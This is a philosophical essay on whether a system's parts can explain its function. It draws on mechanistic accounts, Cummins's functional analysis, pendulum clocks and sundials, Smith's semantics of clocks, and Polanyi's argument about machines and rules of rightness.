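# Explaining what a system does: its parts, its context and outside standards

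## What does it mean to explain a function by a system's parts?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its components, their activities and their organisation. Physiologists explain the circulation of the blood this way when they describe the chambers and valves of the heart, as do engineers when they explain engines and radios. Philosophers of science and of mind disagree about how much the method can explain. The gears of a pendulum clock explain why its hands turn, but it is harder to show that they explain why the clock tells the time, since that also seems to involve the length of the day, the maker's purpose and the people who read the dial. The same disagreement arises over the internal clocks of animals, over computers and brains, and over artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers would like to interpret. Some of the disagreement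 comes from the words used, especially "function", which has at least three meanings in this literature. An argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### Mechanisms

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) notes that the article became one of the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Entities are things, such as molecules or valves, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending, opening or pushing. The definition needs both because a thing by itself causes nothing. Penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia through what it does.

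Their main example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a wave of positive charge spreads along the membrane and reaches the channel, it repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The corkscrew rotates and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, and the arrangement of their charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage inside the cell rises to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts. For Machamer and colleagues, explaining this process means showing how each step makes the next one intelligible.

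A mechanistic explanation has a gap when nobody can name the activity that carries out one of its steps. Filling the gap can make the explanation intelligible, but the explanation can still be false. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It included the energy supply and the place where amino acids join up, but nothing that put the amino acids in the right order. The following year James Watson proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each kind of amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. This would have put the amino acids in order, but the RNA at the assembly site turned out to be too similar across species to account for such different proteins.

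Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism similarly, as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. They dislike describing a mechanism as running from start to finish, which suits a production line better than a body, where most processes run continuously and respond to one another.

A component, on either definition, is more than a piece of matter inside the system's boundary. *Parts and resources*, an article on this problem, gives the example of a wombat that crawls into an engine compartment and falls asleep. The wombat may exchange heat with the engine, but it is not a component of the engine. It is harder to say why not. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a popular test, proposed by Craver, that counts something as a component if investigators can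 change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. Critics have called the test incoherent, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. For most purposes, it is enough to say that something is a component because of what it does inside the system.

Explaining a function by a system's parts does not require deriving it from physics, because deriving something is not the same as explaining it. The older deductive-nomological account equated the two. It held that we explain something by deriving it from laws of nature and starting conditions, which would make biological explanations shorthand for longer physical ones. But we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun, and the shadow does not explain the height. A law may also only describe what needs explaining. For example,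 respiring cells consume oxygen and produce ATP, the molecule in which they store energy, in a ratio of one to three. Stating that ratio as a law does not explain it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain it by the mechanism, in which the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the chain of reactions.

Explaining a system by its parts also requires describing how they are organised. Shuffling the grains in a sandpile doesn't change its mass, but shuffling the parts of a mantle clock destroys the clock. An organised whole often does something that none of its components does. The valves of a heart open and close, but the whole heart pumps, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*. Biologists who take the heart apart therefore also have to put it back together, at least on paper.

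The higher level is still needed once the lower one has been described. The sodium channel belongs to the mechanism that changes the cell's voltage, which belongs to the mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to another. Machamer and colleagues argue that properly understanding the channel requires knowing what it contributes to those larger processes, just as understanding the signalling requires understanding the channel. How far down to go depends on the field. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and rarely have reason to continue to quantum mechanics.

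### Three meanings of "function"

Suppose a stapler is lying on a pile of letters beside an open window, and its weight keeps them from blowing away. Pressing down on the letters is the stapler's causal-role function, meaning what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system. The idea comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). Roughly, a component *x* has the function of doing *φ* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of the capacity of *s* to do *ψ*, if *x* can do *φ* in *s* and the analysis adequately accounts for the capacity to do *ψ* partly by citing that ability. Here *x* is the stapler, *s* is the desk with everything on it, *φ* is pressing down and *ψ* is keeping the letters in place in a draught. The stapler has this function whether or not anyone put it there for this purpose.

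This definition makes it easy for an effect to count as a function. The heart contributes to the noise that the circulatory system makes, so making noise could be called one of its functions. Cummins answered that an analysis is worth having to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, and that a complicated organisation is needed to produce the whole's ability from theirs. An analysis of a loud noise into smaller noises does badly on all three criteria, and so does an analysis of how a weight holds down paper. The spring inside the stapler, which pushes the staples forward, is a better case. But Cummins admitted that this is a matter of degree, and it gives no sharp line between a thing's functions and its other effects.

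The stapler also has a selected function, the effect for which a thing was kept or copied, whether by evolution, learning or design. Its selected function is to fasten sheets of paper together, since that is why people design staplers and keep making them. *Functions From Regulation* opens with the example of a stapler that is malfunctioning because it has staples in it but will not staple. The same stapler may hold down letters as well as ever. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that the usual view, that the maker's intention fixes an artefact's function, is fatally flawed.

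An assigned function is one that a thing has because someone uses it or regards it that way. If the owner of the desk decides that the stapler is now the paperweight, it becomes the paperweight without any change to its parts. A shell from the beach can become a paperweight in the same way. Cummins accepted such functions, and wrote that a block of wood has the function of holding a door open if he regularly uses it as a doorstop. He set them aside because the things whose functions scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and organisms, have no designers or regular users, or none that a scientific theory could properly appeal to.

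Assigning a function to an object sets a standard by which its performance is correct or incorrect. If someone uses a stapler to hold down letters and a gust carries them off, the stapler has failed as a paperweight, though not as a stapler. If nobody had given it that job, the same event would not have been a failure.

### Vehicle and content

Some functions involve being about something. In a car's fuel gauge, the needle's position represents how much fuel is in the tank. The position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the state is about, and so what would have to be true for it to be accurate. When the needle is at the quarter mark, the content is that the tank is a quarter full. Beliefs have content too. The philosopher John Searle uses the word "intentionality" for this feature of representations, that they are about something or directed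 at something. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he treats it as a capacity that comes with certain nervous systems.

The needle can be wrong, and philosophers commonly treat the possibility of being wrong as the mark of a representation. Many physical states vary with something else but are never wrong. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but if a bad year leaves no ring, only a person who uses the rings to work out the tree's age makes an error.

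It is hard to explain how a fuel gauge can be in error. What the needle's position is about must sometimes differ from what causes it, because otherwise no needle could ever misrepresent anything. If the float jammed and the needle stayed at a quarter while the tank ran dry, the position would be about the jammed float, and it would be accurate. The wiring does not obviously separate what the position is about from what causes it, since it connects the needle to a jammed float exactly as it connects it to a moving one. Pointing to the breakdown does not help much either. A gauge in perfect order can show the wrong amount on a steep hill, where the fuel runs to one end of the tank, and a jammed needle can be right by luck.

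### Three claims about what lies outside the parts

People who say that a system's parts cannot explain its function may mean any of three things. The dependence claim is that the function depends on the system's context (its surroundings, history and users). The standard claim is that the function includes a standard of success that the parts do not supply. The interpreter claim is that this standard exists only because someone applies it. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next, as the example of the heart shows.

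A heart circulates blood only if it sits in the right place, with the right support, and connects to veins and arteries. That is dependence, and nobody disputes it. It implies nothing about standards. On Cummins's account, for example, a thing whose function in a system is to pump must be capable of pumping in that system. A heart too deformed to pump does not have pumping as its causal-role function, and so there is nothing that it is failing to do. (Cummins made an exception for talk about the intentions of designers and users, where he thought it proper to say that a device has a function it cannot perform.)

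To many people, a deformed heart looks like the clearest case of something failing at its job. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that a device can have a function it is unable to perform, because the function comes from the device's causal history and not from its present abilities. Theories of selected function develop this claim in detail. If Millikan is right, whether a heart is failing doesn't depend on an interpreter, and hearts were failing long before anyone could notice.

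Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, separates observer-independent features of the world, such as mass, the chemical bond and photosynthesis, from observer-relative ones, which depend on people for their existence. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an essay on his account of technical objects, explains that he counts every function as observer-relative, including biological functions. On this view, it is a fact of nature that the heart moves blood, but the idea that it is supposed to do so comes from us. Functions need not be a matter of opinion, however. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people agree that it is, yet Searle stresses that this is an objective fact that no individual can change by thinking otherwise.

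Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the next, but it is often treated as such. Showing that a device works only in certain surroundings does not show that it can succeed or fail, and showing that it can fail does not show that anyone has to be watching. The mechanists' own definitions leave open whether a function needs an observer. For Machamer and colleagues, calling an activity a function means placing it within some larger setting "taken to be important, vital, or otherwise significant", but they do not say by whom. Their definition requires an interpreter if the scientist decides what is significant, though perhaps not if "vital" means whatever keeps an organism alive.

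### Settling a function and discovering it

Whether a system's parts settle its function is a question about what gives the system that function. One way to ask this is whether two systems could match component for component and still differ in function. Whether an investigator could discover the function from the parts is a separate question about evidence. The parts could settle the function even if no investigator could work it out from them, and they could be enough evidence to identify the function without settling it.

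Cummins imagines a visitor admiring an ancient sundial that nobody built. When the building fell into ruin, a large fragment of stone dropped onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck there, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. The visitor understands what it is for but is mistaken about how it came to be there. A mason could have deliberately set an identical stone in an identical mosaic, so the stone and mosaic neither determine nor, in this case, reveal whether anyone designed the thing as a sundial.

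Often, though, a thing's parts are evidence of its function but do not determine it. A plain stone that someone uses as a hammer soon wears into a rounded shape, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*. An archaeologist who finds it can infer the hammering from the wear. But the shape does not make the stone a hammer, since a stone that a river had worn to the same shape would not have been one. Archaeologists have trouble telling the earliest stone tools from stones shaped only by natural processes.

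A system's parts can also determine a function that nobody is in a position to discover. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that many mechanisms were at work long before any scientist found them. If the causal-role function of the sodium channel depends on what the channel does in the nerve cell, then it had that function before anyone knew that nerve cells existed. In 1954, Watson knew a good deal about the parts of the protein-making machinery but still had the wrong idea of what the RNA was doing.

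## What does a clock's mechanism explain about telling the time?

A pendulum clock is a convenient test of these claims because it has few parts and school physics describes most of what they do. A falling weight pulls on a train of gears. Without the escapement, the gears would spin until the weight hit the floor. The escapement consists of a toothed escape wheel and a rocking anchor linked to the pendulum. Each time the pendulum swings out and back, the anchor lets one tooth of the wheel past, as HowStuffWorks explains. The wheel also gives the pendulum small pushes that replace the energy it loses to friction.

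### From the pendulum to the hands

The pendulum sets the pace of the clock's other parts. When its rod makes a small angle *θ* (in radians) with the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of about *mgθ*, where *m* is the mass of the bob and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a rod of length *L*, the equation of motion is therefore *Lθ″* = −*gθ*, where *θ″* is the acceleration of the angle. The mass cancels out, so a heavier bob swings no faster. The bob swings regularly, with period *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*).

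On Earth, where *g* is about 9.81 m/s², a pendulum 0.994 metres long takes 2 seconds to swing out and back. An escape wheel with 30 teeth then turns once a minute, so the clockmaker can fix the seconds hand to its axle. Gears with a ratio of 60:1 slow this to one turn an hour for the minute hand, and a further 12:1 reduction slows it to one turn every 12 hours for the hour hand. The model clock in *Pendulum Clock* has a separate dial for each hand, so one can follow the chain gear by gear. A museum guide, Uhrenmuseum's *Pendulum clock*, explains more plainly that the gears save people from counting the swings.

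The same formula explains why clocks drift. For small changes, the percentage increase in the period is half the percentage increase in the rod's length (Δ*T*/*T* ≈ Δ*L*/2*L*). An extra millimetre is about 0.1 per cent of the length, so the clock runs about 0.05 per cent slow and loses roughly 43 seconds a day. A steel rod lengthens by about a tenth of a millimetre when the room warms by 10°C, which makes the clock lose about 5 seconds a day. The formula assumes small swings, and wider ones take slightly longer. Widening the swing from 2 degrees to 3 on each side makes the clock lose about 8 seconds a day.

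The mechanism also explains faults. The model clock stops after about half an hour because its weight reaches the floor. If a clockmaker fitted a wheel with 29 teeth instead of 30, the seconds hand would go round in 58 seconds and the clock would gain about 50 minutes a day. From an account of the works, we can answer any number of questions about what would happen if some part were different, without mentioning what anyone wants the clock for.

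### What "slow" adds

If a clock's pendulum is a millimetre too long, a swing that should take 2 seconds takes 2.001, which is exactly what the formula for its period gives. Nothing has gone wrong physically. The clock is slow only in comparison with a standard that is not one of its parts.

If two clocks disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but Brown (2024) points out in *The different faces of time in physics* that the disagreement doesn't show which. At the end of the nineteenth century, the best clock available was the Earth's rotation, but the physicist George FitzGerald knew that the recorded times of ancient eclipses and the drag of the tides gave reason to doubt even this. Brown agrees with FitzGerald that the standard for a clock's accuracy has to come from physical theory. A good clock keeps in step with the measure of time in our best equations for matter. Laboratories now measure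 a second as 9,192,631,770 vibrations of a caesium atom, according to Dava Sobel's article *The Shadow Knows* in Smithsonian Magazine. Because the Earth's rotation doesn't keep to this, timekeepers occasionally add a leap second.

To call something slow as a complaint, we need a standard to compare it with and a reason to hold it to that standard. The Earth's rotation loses time against caesium clocks, but nobody considers this a fault. *Clocks and Time* (Anderson, 1995) defines a clock as any system whose motion can be correlated with another system, which includes almost everything. A glass of water qualifies, since its level falls as the water evaporates. The level falls more slowly on a damp day, but the glass would be running slow only if somebody had marked the hours on its side and meant to tell the time by them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought something similar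 about machines in general.

Calling a clock "slow" can mean that its hands turn too slowly or that they show too early a time. If someone sets a clock five minutes behind in January and it then runs at a perfect rate, it will still be five minutes slow in June, but a repairer who took it apart would find nothing wrong with it.

### Moving the clock, or the hour

Gravity is also outside the clock, but it appears in the formula for the pendulum, so the formula predicts how the clock will run in other places. A pendulum clock that keeps good time in London loses more than two minutes a day at the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. On the Moon, its period would be about 4.9 seconds and the minute hand would take nearly two and a half hours to go round, assuming the weight could still drive the gears with a sixth of its usual force. A watch with a spring and a balance wheel would run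 almost normally there. The parts of a clock therefore explain which features of its surroundings affect its rate.

A watch's mechanism doesn't explain why an accurate watch becomes an hour wrong when its owner crosses into the next time zone. No equation for the mechanism has a term for the boundary. Brown describes these boundaries as largely conventional, and they often stray from the lines of longitude. A clock can also become an hour wrong without being moved or losing time. The Time Museum in Rockford, Illinois, kept 65 of its mechanical clocks running, and Smithsonian Magazine mentions that the staff had to put them forward an hour every spring.

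A change of this kind can also be permanent. Bastian's *Time* describes how standard hours at fixed offsets from Greenwich replaced setting clocks by the local sun around the turn of the twentieth century. The sun takes four minutes to cross one degree of longitude. In a town five degrees west of its new zone's meridian, a clock that had always agreed with the sun would have become twenty minutes slow on the day the council adopted the new time.

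A stopped clock can go from right to wrong without any change in its mechanism, its location or the convention for telling time. If its hands point to three, it is right at three o'clock and wrong a minute later. The mechanism explains why the clock stopped and why its hands are where they are, but not why it is right at one moment and wrong at the other, because the mechanism is in the same state at both.

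### Keeping time and finding it

Somebody has to set a clock before it can tell anyone the time. *Clocks and the Passage of Time* (1995) distinguishes giving the time from measuring it, and suggests that a clock can give the time only by measuring it. If somebody "feeds" the clock the time and it then measures accurately, people can read later times off it. Brown similarly distinguishes reading the position of a clock's hands from using the clock as a stopwatch, and on this view an ordinary clock is a stopwatch that somebody started at a known time.

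A sundial does not have to be set to the right time, as a clock does. It has no moving parts, only a rod or plate called a gnomon, whose shadow falls among lines marked for the hours. Sobel writes that a clock may keep time, but only a sundial can find it. William Andrewes, the dial-maker in Sobel's article, says that the spread of clocks and watches greatly increased the demand for sundials, because people needed something to set their timepieces by.

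A sundial has almost no mechanism, so most of the explanation of how it tells the time concerns its position. The edge of the gnomon that casts the shadow must lie parallel to the Earth's axis, so it is tilted by an angle equal to the latitude. On a horizontal dial at latitude *φ*, the line for *t* hours after noon makes an angle *α* with the noon line, where tan *α* = sin *φ* × tan(15°*t*). The line for three o'clock is therefore 38 degrees from the noon line in London but only 27 degrees in Cairo. The New York Review of Books recounts that Rome's first public sundial was a trophy of war from Sicily. If its maker had laid it out for Sicily, some four degrees further south, it would have been slightly wrong in the Forum, even undamaged. Sobel's own dial works only in her garden. She had it made to show daylight saving time because she mostly consults it in the warmer months, so in winter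 it must be an hour ahead of her wristwatch.

Even a perfectly placed sundial shows a different time from an accurate clock on most days of the year. The Earth moves faster along its orbit when it is nearer the sun, and its axis is tilted, so the interval from one solar noon to the next varies a little, while a clock runs at the average rate. The differences build up until the sundial is about 16 minutes ahead of the clock in early November and about 14 minutes behind it in mid-February. Astronomers call this difference the equation of time, and anyone who wants clock time from a sundial has to correct for it.

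In November a sundial is 16 minutes ahead of a clock, and either one can be corrected to match the other. For some decades after the first pendulum clocks, many people still wanted the sun's time, and clockmakers built "equation clocks" with an extra mechanism to show it. Whether the dial or the clock needed correcting depended on which kind of time people had decided to live by, so nobody could have settled it by examining the shadow or the pendulum.

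### The works and the face

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *The Semantics of Clocks* (1988) that a clock both represents the time and takes part in it. The works of a clock have to take an hour to show that an hour has gone by, whereas a map of a river doesn't have to flow. Smith called this the participatory nature of clocks, and Viera builds on the idea in *The Sense of Time*.

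Viera traces the causes in a mechanical watch from the spring through the gears to the hands, and observes that "time itself is not another cog in the machinery". Brown makes the same point by comparing a clock with a thermometer. The mercury in a thermometer exchanges energy with the patient's body, but a clock exchanges nothing with time. We therefore can't explain how a clock represents the time by tracing a cause from the thing measured to the reading, as we can with a thermometer. According to Viera, a clock can represent the time because physical laws make its parts move at a predictable rate, so each position of the hands corresponds to the right time of day if someone has set the clock properly.

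Smith's conclusion was that an account of the works and an account of what the face says have to be joined. For a simple case, the join fits on one line. Let *R*(*t*) be the time that the hands show at moment *t*, and *C*(*t*) the correct time at that place. If the clock runs at a constant rate *k*, where *k* = 1 is perfect, and nobody changes the convention in the meantime, then its error is

*R*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) = [*R*(0) − *C*(0)] + (*k* − 1)*t*

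The works explain *k* but not the first term on the right, which depends on how somebody set the clock and what the correct time was when they did. Viera's two examples of clock error match the two terms. Worn gears change *k*, while forgetting to reset a watch after a flight makes the first term large. The errors can also cancel. If someone sets a clock five minutes fast and it loses 43 seconds a day, it will be exactly right after about a week, and its works explain only part of the reason.

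Even *R* is more than a fact about the hands. To get a time from their angles, we need a rule for reading the dial, such as that the short hand counts hours and twelve is at the top. We also need to know which moment the reading is about. Viera argues that it is always about the present, so when the hands are at five, the content is that it is *now* five o'clock. The reading ascribes a property to whichever moment is present, and it is wrong if that moment lacks the property. The same vehicle, the hands at five, is therefore about a different moment each time it recurs. If the reading instead meant that the present moment is identical to five o'clock, then five o'clock on Wednesday and five o'clock on Thursday would be the same moment.

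The position of the hands also doesn't identify a single moment, because it recurs every cycle. Anderson notes that people identify the moment by other things that change between cycles, such as the date. With a twelve-hour dial, people can usually tell whether it is 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. by looking out of the window.

Smith returned to these questions in a larger book, *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). Toribio's critical review of the book, *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), distinguishes constitution from "institution". A piece of metal is gold by constitution, because of what it is made of, while a chess piece is a queen by institution, because of its role in the game, whatever it is made of. Most things are what they are partly through each, and a clock seems to be one of them. The two-second swing comes from the rod, given the local gravity, while the hand's position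 means "three o'clock" only because of a practice of dividing up the day.

The review also describes what Smith called an inscription error, in which a theorist projects assumptions onto a system and then mistakes them for discoveries about it. This is easy to do with a clock. Someone who already knows that an hour has sixty minutes may look at the 60:1 gearing and conclude that the gears themselves represent minutes. But the same gears would have the same ratio in a coffee grinder, where it would have nothing to do with minutes.

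### Slack between the clock and the sun

In the 1996 book, Smith added that representing requires some causal slack between a sign and what it stands for. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) sets out his examples, beginning with the sunflower. An ordinary sunflower, at least in legend, turns to follow the sun and droops when the sun goes behind a tree. Smith imagines a "super-sunflower" that keeps turning while the sun is hidden, at about a quarter of a degree a minute, so that it faces roughly the right way when the sun comes out. Light drives the ordinary flower, but the super-sunflower stays coordinated with the sun even when the sun is not acting on it, which Smith regards as the forerunner of meaning.

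A sundial, like the ordinary sunflower, depends on the sun. Its shadow can't drift out of step with the sun, but it vanishes at night and under cloud, and Cabinet's *Sundials* says these limitations led people to find other ways of keeping time. A clock set at noon, like the super-sunflower, keeps running through the night without the sun. That independence also means it can go wrong, because the sun doesn't correct it.

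Another of Smith's examples shows that too much slack is as bad as too little. A computer stores a word of 32 bits, 19 of which are ones, and next to it a short code that records the number 19. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the word will have 18 or 20 ones, the code will still record 19, and the mismatch will reveal the error. The code would be useless if it changed whenever the word did, or if it changed at random. Smith imagines two worlds at these extremes. One consists entirely of interlocking gears that turn together without slipping, and the other of particles that drift through a void and never interact. Representation could not arise in either. The inside of a clock resembles a small piece of the first world. Anyone can work out where the minute hand is from the exact position of the hour hand, but it would be odd to say that one hand represents the other.

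Slack explains how a clock and the sun can get out of step, but not why we should then say that the clock is wrong. Two pendulums of the same length, hanging in separate houses, will also stay roughly in step for a while and then drift, and neither is wrong about the other. In Smith's description of the super-sunflower, by contrast, staying in step with the sun matters in some way to the plant's survival or well-being. That seems to be the source of the standard by which the plant can be wrong. According to Keer, Smith accepted that examples like this are too simple to have genuine content.

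Some kinds of error don't require slack, either. A sundial's shadow has almost no slack relative to the sun, but the dial still gives the wrong time if someone has installed it crookedly. Slack also allows a clock to drift into error after a correct start.

### Whether anyone has to be reading it

The clock example supports the dependence claim. Gravity affects how fast a pendulum clock runs, and whether the clock is right depends on where it is, how someone set it and which time convention is in force. The example also supports the standard claim, at least if the clock's function is telling the time. A mechanist could reply that the mechanism's only function is to turn the hands steadily, which involves no standard. That is a fair account of its causal-role function, but a clock can turn its hands steadily all year and still be five minutes slow the whole time.

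The interpreter claim is harder to assess. In its favour, hours are a human invention, and *Clocking time* argues that only humans time things, using some material processes as clocks. On this view, a swinging weight becomes a clock when somebody uses it to time something.

*The Self from Time to Time* (1980) points the other way. Its target is the philosopher Zemach, who took a statement of the time to be about where the speaker is located in time. The article objects that Big Ben truly says what time it is, though Big Ben is not a self and has no location of that kind to report. Clocks could carry on doing this after everyone was dead, and what they said would still be true or false, just as the words in books and on road signs would be. (With nobody to look after it, Big Ben would presumably soon stop, and by the same reasoning it would then be right twice a day.)

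The comparison with road signs limits what the argument can prove. A sign giving the distance to London would stay true even if there were no drivers left, but only because people once settled what its words and numerals mean and put it at that spot on the road. The same is true of Big Ben. The example is therefore a good reason to reject the interpreter claim if that claim requires somebody to be reading the clock now, but not if it requires only that somebody once gave the dial its meaning.

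The claim is also more plausible for some parts of the standard than for others. People chose to divide the day into 24 hours and chose where the time zones end. They had less freedom over what counts as an equal interval. Brown follows the mathematician Henri Poincaré in calling even this a convention, since physicists pick the measure of time that makes their equations simplest. But clocks built on atomic and nuclear frequencies all seem to follow the same measure, without anyone having arranged it. It still doesn't follow that a pendulum should keep the same time as they do. An ordinary clock should because people want to catch trains by it. Every clock with a dial has had a maker or a user, so these clocks can't show whether the standard could exist without either. The internal clocks of animals might, since nobody built them or reads them.

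## Why think that a function needs a standard from outside the system?

Michael Polanyi, John Searle and Saul Kripke each offered an argument about standards that does not depend on clocks. Polanyi's is about machines of every kind, Searle's is about the heart, and Kripke's is about adding. All three support the standard claim, that a function includes a measure of success that the components do not supply. Polanyi and Searle also made the interpreter claim, that this measure exists only because someone applies it, but for that they needed a further premise that is much easier to doubt.

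### Polanyi on dual control

Polanyi accepted that machines never break the laws of physics, but he argued in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) that those laws are only one of two principles that control a machine. The other is the machine's design, which restricts physical processes and harnesses them to a purpose. He called this dual control. When a machine breaks, the laws still apply, but the design no longer restricts the physical processes. If a clock's cord snaps, the weight falls to the floor under the same gravity that was turning the gears.

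Polanyi described the design as a set of boundary conditions, which is what physicists call the facts they need, in addition to the laws, to make a prediction. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, he had to choose the angle. A solid ball rolls down a slope of angle *β* with an acceleration of (5/7)*g* sin *β*, and this formula holds for any *β*.

In *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* (Holton, Polanyi and colleagues), the transcript of a 1967 panel discussion, Polanyi made the point mathematically. Many laws of nature are differential equations, and solving one leaves constants that the equation does not fix. The equation for a freely swinging pendulum, *Lθ″* = −*gθ*, has the solution *θ*(*t*) = *A* cos(*t*√(*g*/*L*) + *δ*). This holds for any *A* and *δ*, which depend on how far somebody pulled the bob aside and when they let go. It also holds for any length of rod, which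 the clockmaker chose.

Having a boundary is not enough to make something a machine. A saucepan is a boundary for the soup inside it, but the cook is interested in the soup. With a machine, we are interested in the boundary, much as a chess enthusiast follows a player's strategy and takes the rules for granted. Polanyi called these the test-tube type and the machine type of boundary, and he allowed that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one into the other. This is awkward for his claim that dual control separates machines and living things from the rest of nature, because a real division in nature should not depend on what we attend to.

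### Rules of rightness

In his 1954 Chicago lecture *Rules of Rightness*, Polanyi imagined someone faced with a machine whose purpose they do not know. They make an exact physical and chemical map of the machine and can use it to predict every configuration the machine will take in any circumstances. But they cannot tell whether a predicted event would be the machine doing its job or a disastrous breakdown. Polanyi thought the map is useless to them until they guess what the machine is for, except perhaps for working out how to transport it.

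*Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"* (Mullins, 2023) reports that the long-lost lecture was recently found in the archive of Polanyi's brother Karl, and that much of its material had gone into *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The lecture's title refers to principles like those in a patent, which sets out how a machine's parts act on one another to achieve its purpose. A good patent leaves out materials and sizes unless they matter. Patents don't cover failures, so if a boiler bursts or a crankshaft snaps, we need an engineer who knows about strain and corrosion to explain why.

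Polanyi saw the same pattern in logic and law. We justify a valid inference with logical reasons, but to explain a blunder we look for a psychological cause, such as tiredness. A judge's correct ruling follows from the law, while a wrong one may come from bias.

Physical causes explain a system's successes as well as its failures. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly *pr*/*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. At a pressure of 1 megapascal, a boiler with a radius of half a metre and a wall 10 millimetres thick has a stress of 50 megapascals, which mild steel bears easily. If rust thins the wall to 1 millimetre, the stress is 500 megapascals and the boiler bursts. The same formula applies in both cases, and no term in it marks the second as a failure. Engineers even fit some pressure vessels with a thin disc that is meant to burst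 before the vessel does, so bursting counts as success for the disc.

Polanyi allows for this in a more careful statement, where he wrote that a system of causes that accounts for both successes and failures "necessarily ignores the difference between what is right and wrong" by the rules in question. His argument runs as follows.

1. A machine is something that can work or fail, according to the rules of its design.
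2. A complete physical account describes its working and its failing in the same terms, and does not mark which is which.
3. So the difference between working and failing comes from something that the physical account leaves out.
4. Rules of this kind exist only because some person is committed to them.
5. So a machine exists, as a machine, only because some person accepts a purpose for it.

Steps 1 to 3 would establish the standard claim, and steps 4 and 5 the interpreter claim. The person in step 4 can be anyone. Polanyi said we can recognise a purpose either by sharing it or by believing that someone else has it. We can even recognise rules that nothing could follow. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel with weights on its rim, whose fall would keep it turning for ever. Polanyi was sure it could never work, because it would violate the conservation of energy, but he still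 understood what would count as its working.

### Rivers and canals

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who sat on the 1967 panel, agreed that nobody can derive a boundary condition from a law, but objected that this is just as true of systems that have nothing to do with life or machines. If an explanation had to derive its boundary conditions from its laws, physicists could not explain anything. The banks of a river help determine how the water flows, and the laws of fluids do not determine the shape of the banks. Physicists can take that shape for granted when they study the flow, and still explain it physically in a separate investigation.

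Polanyi did not answer this consistently. He conceded to the panel that lifeless nature also contains irreducible boundaries, for example in the atmosphere, and said that living things differ in holding vastly more information per cubic centimetre, which is a difference of degree. In his 1968 article, he said instead that machines and organisms form systems of dual control, unlike the boundaries studied in geology and astronomy. But his account of dual control already includes a purpose, so it can't also be evidence that a purpose is something beyond physics.

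Boundaries do not have to come from outside the system. Agler's *Emergence from Within and Without* discusses a criticism of Polanyi by the philosopher Alicia Juarrero, who argues that the parts of a system can create boundary conditions for one another. One of Agler's examples is the Briggs–Rauscher reaction, in which a chemical mixture cycles repeatedly between two phases. A fast process produces iodine, but only while the level of iodide is low. A slow process then uses up the iodine until the fast one can start again. The mixture switches between phases without outside intervention. Chemists call it a clock reaction, but it cannot run late, because nothing in the mixture sets a time it should keep. Agler thinks that Polanyi partly anticipated the criticism, since Polanyi described the growth of an embryo as driven from within, though not always clearly.

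The mathematician Jacob Bronowski made a broader complaint in *New Concepts in the Evolution of Complexity* (1970). He classed Polanyi with the vitalists, who hold that the laws of physics are not enough to explain life, and accused him of confusing different meanings of "plan" and "purpose". Bronowski argued that we can understand how the parts of a cell work together in the same terms as any other molecular process. A cell keeps going when something disturbs it, but he found this no more mysterious than a stone continuing to fall.

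These replies refute the claim that machines are special because the laws of physics leave their structure open. They don't affect mechanistic explanation, since mechanists never tried to derive a clock's organisation from the laws of motion. Polanyi's operational principle, an account of how the parts act on one another, is very nearly a mechanistic explanation, to which he added only the machine's purpose.

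Steps 1 to 3 still hold because they do not depend on the claim about laws. Suppose we add everything Nagel asked for to the physical account, including the boundaries and how they formed. The account will then explain in the same way why a river and a canal each burst their banks in a wet spring. But only the canal has failed, and we could not learn this from the water, the soil or the slope.

The thought experiment with the map is less convincing. An engineer who mapped an unfamiliar clock would notice gear ratios of 60 and 12, and would probably guess what it was for. Polanyi could reply that the engineer was drawing on knowledge of human purposes. But the map also leaves out everything outside the machine. John Platt, a biophysicist on the panel, borrowed an example from the physicist Donald MacKay, in which someone understands a neon tube completely, down to the electrons, without realising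 that it reads "Joe's Bar and Grill". The example is a good reason to add the street, the signwriter and the drinkers who can read to the map, but it gives no reason yet to think that the larger map would still leave something out.

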